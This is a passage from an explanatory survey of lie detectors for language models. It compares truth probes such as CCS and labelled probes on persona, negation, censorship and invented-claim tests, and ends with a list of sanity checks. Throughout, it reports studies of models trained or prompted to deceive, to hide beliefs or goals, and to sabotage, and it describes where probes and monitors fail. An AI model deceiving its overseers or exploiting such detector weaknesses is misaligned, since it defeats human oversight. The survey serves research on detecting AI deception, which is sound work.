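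The default probe scored 0.374, below chance, on questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict what it says elsewhere. Instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised this to 0.697. Probes trained on labeled examples from each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate honest from deceptive replies, though these probes may have used any feature that differed between the two groups.

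Probes can also transfer in only one direction. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) found that labelled probes trained on spontaneous deception, which the model produced without an instruction, were nearly perfect on instructed deception. But probes trained on instructed deception to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty did no better than chance on spontaneous deception. This is a problem for lie detectors because instructed lies are the easiest to collect.

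Another way to reduce the effect of context is to end every test with the same question. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) ask the model whether its last message was a lie and apply a probe to the activation at its "yes" or "no". They trained the probe with labels, on prompts that told the model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that the probe reached AUROCs of about 0.74 to 0.83 on models that lied to serve hidden goals.

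### Personas that believe falsehoods

A probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions may detect only the instruction, not whether the reply is true. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with 15 personas, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Three models answered about 100 questions for each persona, once in character with false answers and once as an ordinary assistant with true ones.

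In the first test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognising the persona prompt. In the second, both answers followed the persona prompt. A third test contrasted correct answers with answers that obeyed the instructions. The model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets, and the choices were "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, and "[11]", which is wrong but in the required format.

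The study compares eight earlier probes with a new one. Of the eight, the probe by Zou and colleagues comes closest to being label-free. It applies PCA to the differences between activations on the same true statements under honest and untruthful instructions, so the statements need no labels, but the researcher does know which instruction is which. Researchers at Anthropic proposed another of the eight in 2024 to catch models trained to misbehave when given a trigger. It uses only the difference between "yes" and "no" after the question "Are you a helpful AI?"

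The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Probe | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA on honest and untruthful instructions (Zou) | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions, labelled (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| "Did you lie?", labelled | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements in a chat, labelled | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
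| "Are you a helpful AI?" (Anthropic) | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| New probe, labelled | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The Goldowsky-Dill probe fell below chance once the prompt no longer revealed the answer. PCA did better, although it was trained on almost the same instructions and statements. But it scored only 0.588 on a test where earlier wrong answers in the prompt made another wrong answer more likely. Leaving out labels for the statements neither caused nor prevented the failures.

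In the obedience test, almost every earlier probe ranked a wrong answer that followed the instruction above a right answer that didn't. This is another example of Jayabahu's ambiguity, because the true answer in ordinary training data is usually also the one that follows instructions. The ambiguity also explains why truth probes do so poorly when a model is told to lie, since the lie is then the answer that follows instructions.

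The new probe trains on true and false statements, their negations, and questions where the system prompt tells the model to answer wrongly. In those questions, the true answer differs from the one the model is told to give, so a perfect score on the third test is expected. The score of 0.976 with unfamiliar personas is better evidence that the probe tracks truth rather than obedience. A label-free method couldn't learn this distinction from the same examples, because only a label shows which answer is correct.

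The researchers count a reply as a lie if it contradicts the answer the model gives as an ordinary assistant. A model prompted to play a flat-earther therefore counts as lying when it denies that the Earth is round, even though it is following the prompt.

### Censored Chinese models

Models can also state falsehoods because of their ordinary training. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models from the Chinese company Alibaba on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and Falun Gong. The models often gave false answers but sometimes correct ones, which suggests that they had the knowledge.

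The researchers first reproduced the Goldowsky-Dill probe on Llama 3.3 70B, where it reached an AUROC of 0.963 on role-play involving deception. For the Qwen models, they tried ten pairs of instructions at every layer and compared the results on three labeled datasets: the role-play data, TruthfulQA and ten questions about censored subjects.

The best wording differed by model. For Qwen3-32B, it was "Your role is to provide factual and accurate information", paired with its opposite and read at layer 47. For Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, it was "Pretend to be someone who always provides accurate information", paired with a prompt to pretend to be someone who often spreads misinformation and read at layer 20. Both wordings mention accuracy, which may suit a task about factual errors. Most of the other eight mention only honesty or trustworthiness.

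The final test used answers to 90 other questions about censored subjects, without the training instructions. The researchers left out answers that were partly true and partly false. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on truthful answers and the accuracy on untruthful answers.

| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled probe | 71.3% | 82.7% |
| The model judges its answer as if another model had written it | 86.3% | 83.2% |
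| The model is asked whether its last answer was inaccurate | 75.3% | 34.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini judges the answer | 91.8% | 96.3% |

The probe detected untruthful answers about as well as asking the smaller model directly, and clearly worse than asking the larger one. Asking the smaller model worked far better when the prompt attributed its answers to someone else. On Qwen3-32B, the probe flagged 86% of untruthful answers but also 43% of truthful ones. The researchers had set its threshold to flag only 1% of ordinary chat replies, so a threshold set on one kind of text can produce far more false alarms on another.

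The validation scores predicted these results poorly. Even the winning settings had AUROCs of only about 0.55 on the ten censored questions, and 0.61 and 0.53 on TruthfulQA. Selection alone can produce scores this low. If ten wordings all had a true AUROC of 0.5 and each measurement had a standard error of 0.05, the highest measured AUROC would average about 0.58, and searching many layers would raise it further. The two models may therefore have ended up with different wordings partly by chance.

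The 90 test questions were separate, so this selection doesn't inflate the final accuracies. But those accuracies are for a wording chosen with labelled examples for one model. A researcher would need labels to repeat the search on another model, and also to choose a wording for CCS.

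## What a disagreement between probe and answer shows

A lie detector built on a truth probe flags a model's answer when it differs from the probe's output. To call the flagged answer a lie, a researcher must also show that the probe responds to truth, that it responds to truth as the model represents it, and that it still does so under the prompt in question. The researcher must then show that the model answered against what it represents as true, and not by mistake.

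### From a flag to a lie

A probe may disagree with the model's answer because the probe has found a distractor. In the random-word experiment, a probe that separated "Banana" from "Shed" would disagree with a perfectly accurate model on about half of the reviews, and the probe would be wrong each time.

The probe may also respond to another person's viewpoint. A probe that tracks common belief would flag a model for correctly rejecting a popular misconception. It would also miss a model that repeated the misconception while internally representing the truth, which is one of the failures CCS was meant to catch.

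A probe may disagree with the model's answer because the truth direction has shifted since the probe was trained, or because the probe learned a direction that fails in a new context. After the chakra conversation, Gemma 3 27B was still 95% accurate on general questions. A CCS probe that was wrong on at least half of those questions must have disagreed with at least 45% of the model's answers, and the model would have been correct in at least nine in ten of those disagreements.

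Even an accurate probe will disagree with a model that has made an ordinary mistake. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined how confident GPT2-XL, GPT-J and probes trained on labelled data were when probe and model disagreed. Often the model was confidently wrong and the probe was unsure. In other cases, the probe and the model were each better on different questions. Cases in which both were confident and only the probe was right were common on just one of three datasets, CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. GPT-J's accuracy on CREAK was 50.4%, so it was guessing rather than concealing correct answers. The researchers used one template per experiment and think a better one could change the CREAK results substantially.

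On science questions, GPT-J was 84.1% accurate, the probe 88.6%, and a weighted average of their outputs 90.5%. The model's answers therefore contained correct information that the probe missed. This wouldn't happen if the probe captured all the model's information and the answers only distorted it.

### Changed beliefs, roles and reflexes

A model can also contradict what it says elsewhere without lying. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) used a system prompt to tell Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. They found it very hard to get Gemini to drop this claim, but when a prompt from the MASK benchmark gave it a role, asking it to stop role-playing almost always worked. They conclude that the Qwen prompt changed what the model believed about itself. Telling Gemini to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have the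 same effect, which suggests that it wasn't just obeying its system prompt.

In another test, the user claimed to be making a biological weapon and allowed only a one-letter answer to a technical question. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan, so the false answer was hardly deceptive.

A model can be trained to make false statements without believing they are false. If it was trained to answer wrongly when it meets a certain name, it may have learned only an automatic response to the name. *Did you lie?* surveys seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive and finds limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. Its researchers therefore trained new models and looked for behaviour that depended on the hidden belief. One model denied knowing the user's gender but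 used feminine forms when it translated the user's sentences into French. This is better evidence of a lie than a probe score, because the model used the information it denied having.

### How many flags would be lies

In the 2023 tests of misleading prompts on UnifiedQA, 73% of the model's answers were false under the strongest prompt. The CCS probe flagged 70% of all answers as false, and 86% of those flags were correct. It therefore caught about 82% of the false answers (0.70 × 0.86 / 0.73). On clean prompts, it flagged 24% of answers, and about half of those flags were correct.

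Suppose 1 answer in 100 is a lie. Among 10,000 answers, the detector would flag about 82 of the 100 lies. It would also flag 2,376 (24%) of the other 9,900 answers. Only about 3% of the flagged answers would be lies.

The rate of 1 in 100 is invented, so this calculation is not an estimate for any real system. It assumes that lies are as easy to detect as false answers that the prompt asked for, and that honest answers resemble UnifiedQA's answers to clean prompts. The published figures are also averages over several datasets, so combining them is only approximate.

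About half of the 2,376 false alarms would be ordinary mistakes, so a flagged answer would be wrong about half the time, compared with 15% of all answers to clean prompts. Disagreement is therefore a reasonable basis for checking an answer, though it is weak evidence of a lie.

If r is the share of answers that are lies, d the share of lies that the detector flags and f the share of other answers that it flags, then

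share of flags that are lies = r·d / (r·d + (1 − r)·f).

When lies are rare, reducing the false alarm rate f helps far more than raising the detection rate d. In the example, detecting every lie would raise the share only from 3% to 4%, while reducing f to 1% would raise it to 45%.

Some labelled probes have false-alarm rates this low, but only on certain kinds of text. The Goldowsky-Dill probe originally detected at least 96% of deceptive replies with 1% false alarms. *Did you lie?* reports a discrepancy in the code that set the probe's threshold, and correcting it reduced detection to about 73%. A probe of the same kind did much worse on Qwen3-32B's answers about censored subjects, as the previous section described. The table uses the same invented rate of lying for all three detectors.

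| Detector | Lies flagged | Other answers flagged | Flags per 10,000 answers | Share that are lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS on UnifiedQA | 82% | 24% | 82 lies, 2,376 others | 3% |
| Goldowsky-Dill probe, corrected threshold | 73% | 1% | 73 lies, 99 others | 42% |
| Similar probe, censored subjects | 86% | 43% | 86 lies, 4,257 others | 2% |

### Negated statements and the limits of coherence

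In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argue that neither labelled probes nor CCS had been shown to read a model's beliefs. They tested both on LLaMA-30B, a decoder-only model from Meta.

Their labelled probes were small neural networks trained on statements about subjects such as animals and cities. The probes were 81–83% accurate on scientific facts, a subject left out of training, but only 37–41% accurate on negated versions of such facts. The researchers then added the affirmative facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, but accuracy on negated facts rose only to 53–60%. They concluded that the probes had probably learned something that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences.

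Later work suggests a narrower conclusion. Levinstein and Herrmann probed only late layers, and their negated training examples all came from one subject. When other researchers retrained probes on negated statements, the probes did almost as well on those as on the originals (see the section on rewording).

For CCS, each statement was paired with its negation, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes reached losses of 0.003 to 0.013, far below the 0.2 that a probe would get by scoring every statement 0.4. Yet their accuracy was only 50–57%, close to the 50% floor. In two of the three layers tested, the probes had learned to detect the negation, giving affirmative statements an average score of at least 0.97 and negated ones at most 0.04.

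Centring should have prevented this. The journal version, *Still no lie detector for language models* (2024), adds the correction that centring failed to prevent it only for nonlinear probes. After centring, affirmative and negated statements have the same average position along every direction, so a linear probe can't separate them by their averages, but a nonlinear probe can still use differences in how the two groups are spread out. The linear probes, which CCS normally uses, also failed, because they found other directions with a low loss and no correlation with truth.

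The conceptual argument is that truth is not the only thing that behaves coherently. For any property P of a statement x,

Pr(x is true and has P) + Pr(x is false or lacks P) = 1.

If P is "commonly believed", a probe could score the affirmative statement by the first term and the negated one by the second, and be perfectly consistent without measuring truth. This rival is somewhat contrived, because the probe has to apply a different rule to each half of the pair. If it applied "true and commonly believed" to both, an obscure truth and its negation would both score low, and the consistency loss would penalise this. Common belief by itself, discussed earlier, is a simpler rival. Levinstein and Herrmann add that requiring scores to obey all the laws of probability would exclude some rivals but still fall far short of isolating truth.

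A CCS score does not measure the model's confidence, because training favours extreme scores even when that confidence is low. Scores of 0.6 and 0.4 have a confidence loss of 0.16, while scores of 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of 0.0001. An extreme score therefore can't show that the model knew its answer was false.

### Whether models have beliefs

Some critics would reject talk of models lying. Emily Bender and colleagues, and separately Murray Shanahan, argued that a system that only predicts the next word has no model of the world or beliefs about it. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching it. An investor may care only about profit and still need accurate beliefs about companies. Similarly, representing what is true may help a model predict text.

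The reply shows only that a model could have beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann accept this and treat whether a particular model has them as a largely empirical question. Some tasks reward accurate beliefs, while others don't reward having beliefs at all.

High accuracy doesn't show that a probe has found what the model believes, either. Suppose someone's uncle is always wrong about share prices. Reversing his advice gives perfect forecasts, but he doesn't believe them. Herrmann and Levinstein's later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), proposes four requirements for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The reversed advice fails the use requirement because the uncle doesn't act on it. CCS rewards one simple form of coherence and doesn't test accuracy, uniformity or use. The experiment that moved a premise along the truth direction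 bears on use, because the move changed how the model represented a later claim.

### Claims the model knows nothing about

A probe that can only label claims true or false cannot show when the model has no information about a claim. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, studied such claims in 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, as well as statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate".

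The researchers used conformal prediction to let ordinary labelled probes abstain. It turned each score into a set of plausible labels, and a statement counted as "neither" unless its set contained exactly one label. Even so, the probes often confidently classified invented statements as true or false. Probes trained on all three classes (true, false and neither) did substantially better. The directions for "true" and "false" were also not exact opposites, so a lack of evidence that a statement is true need not be evidence that it is false.

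This gives a lie detector another source of false alarms. If a model guesses "yes" about a town it has no information on and the probe returns a confident "no", the detector flags a lie although the model was only guessing. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad didn't test CCS, but its confidence loss penalises the uncertain scores that such a claim should get. Bias in a model's own answers can also make them disagree with the probe when the model isn't lying. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, chose "false" too often when the researchers asked it directly.

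Invented names may also differ from the names in a model's training data, so the three-class probes may partly detect odd names rather than missing knowledge. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad agree that the statements with invented names need further validation. Real but obscure towns would make a harder test.

### The case for an imperfect detector

A detector can be useful without proving a lie. *Did you lie?* distinguishes a "weak hope", that lie detectors can be one auditing tool among several, from a "strong hope", that they can support claims such as a 95% probability that a model doesn't believe it has a certain goal. The weak hope only requires the detector to respond to something that tends to accompany lying.

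Weak evidence can add up. In the UnifiedQA illustration, the detector is about 3.4 times as likely to flag a lie as another answer, so one flag raises the odds of a lie from 1:99 to 3.4:99. If four detectors of this quality made independent errors and all flagged the same answer, the probability of a lie would be nearly 60%. Probes that read the same activations won't make independent errors, as the high agreement between CCS and PCA suggests. Another kind of evidence, such as the model's written reasoning, should add more than another probe.

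Labelled probes have had some success in this supporting role. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that, at a 1% false alarm rate, a probe on a large Qwen3.5 model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3. They also recorded models' answers to exam questions and then pressured the models to change them. Probes detected this almost perfectly in Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters, but so did asking the models themselves.

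The "Did you lie?" probe was less accurate on models trained to lie than on the original models when prompts told them to lie, with median balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.81. The trained models' written reasoning revealed the beliefs they hid. A language model that read this reasoning reached 0.82, although it had an advantage because the cases were selected by their reasoning.

The argument for label-free methods in particular is that accurate labels can be hard to get. Levinstein and Herrmann give examples that nobody can label with confidence, such as whether a $15 minimum wage would increase unemployment. Wrong labels can also favour the wrong probe. If 5% of the labels reflect a shared human error, a probe for human belief scores 100% against them and a perfect truth probe scores only 95%. Farquhar and colleagues accept that accurate labels would be especially hard to get for a system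 that knows more than people do, and say it is unclear whether this problem is harder than the one they raise. But a probe trained without labels may also find human belief, so the difficulty of labelling is a reason to want a label-free method, but it isn't evidence that CCS works.

Questions about chance partly avoid this problem. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest describing an urn with six yellow balls and four purple ones, then probing the claim that a ball drawn at random is purple. The right score is 0.4, so the researcher has a precise target without having to settle a disputed fact.

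An answer that the probe doesn't flag may still be deceptive. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open-source models and found that some could reliably deceive with misleading statements that were not false. A perfect truth detector should rate such statements as true.

### Checks across prompts

Farquhar and colleagues offer their altered prompts as sanity checks for future methods, and later work suggests further checks. Researchers should fix the probe's layer, sign and threshold before running the checks, since choosing these settings again for each prompt could hide a failure.

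1. Add an irrelevant word or opinion at random, and score the probe against the added text as well as against the truth.
2. Give a character a false belief without telling the model to express it. von Klinski and colleagues did this with a character called Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13. Put the true and false answers after the same prompt, so that the prompt can't reveal which is which.
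3. Put each statement into many templates that were absent from training, and count how often its verdict changes. The variance method described earlier can separate the effect of the template from that of the statement.
4. Negate the statements, and check that the verdicts reverse.
5. Place unrelated text before the claim, then relevant text of the same length. Only the relevant text should move the score much.
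6. Include invented subjects, obscure real ones and questions about chance. The probe should not be confident when the model has no basis for an answer.
7. Measure false alarms on honest mistakes, fiction and role-play, in the kind of text that the detector will monitor.
8. Report results separately for each kind of lie. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), detectors with overall AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 separated instructed deception from truthful replies almost perfectly but barely detected deception that no instruction had asked for.
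9. Establish what the model believes without using the probe. Researchers can ask the question several times under a neutral prompt, remove the reason to lie, or test behaviour that depends on the belief, as in the French translations.
10. Compare the probe with simply asking the model. Anthropic found that models classifying their own statements as truthful or not reached an average AUROC of 0.82, and its best technique reached only 0.88.
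11. Keep some tests back until the design is final. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for features that the probe might confuse with truth. When true and false answers followed the same persona prompt, its AUROC was 0.171.
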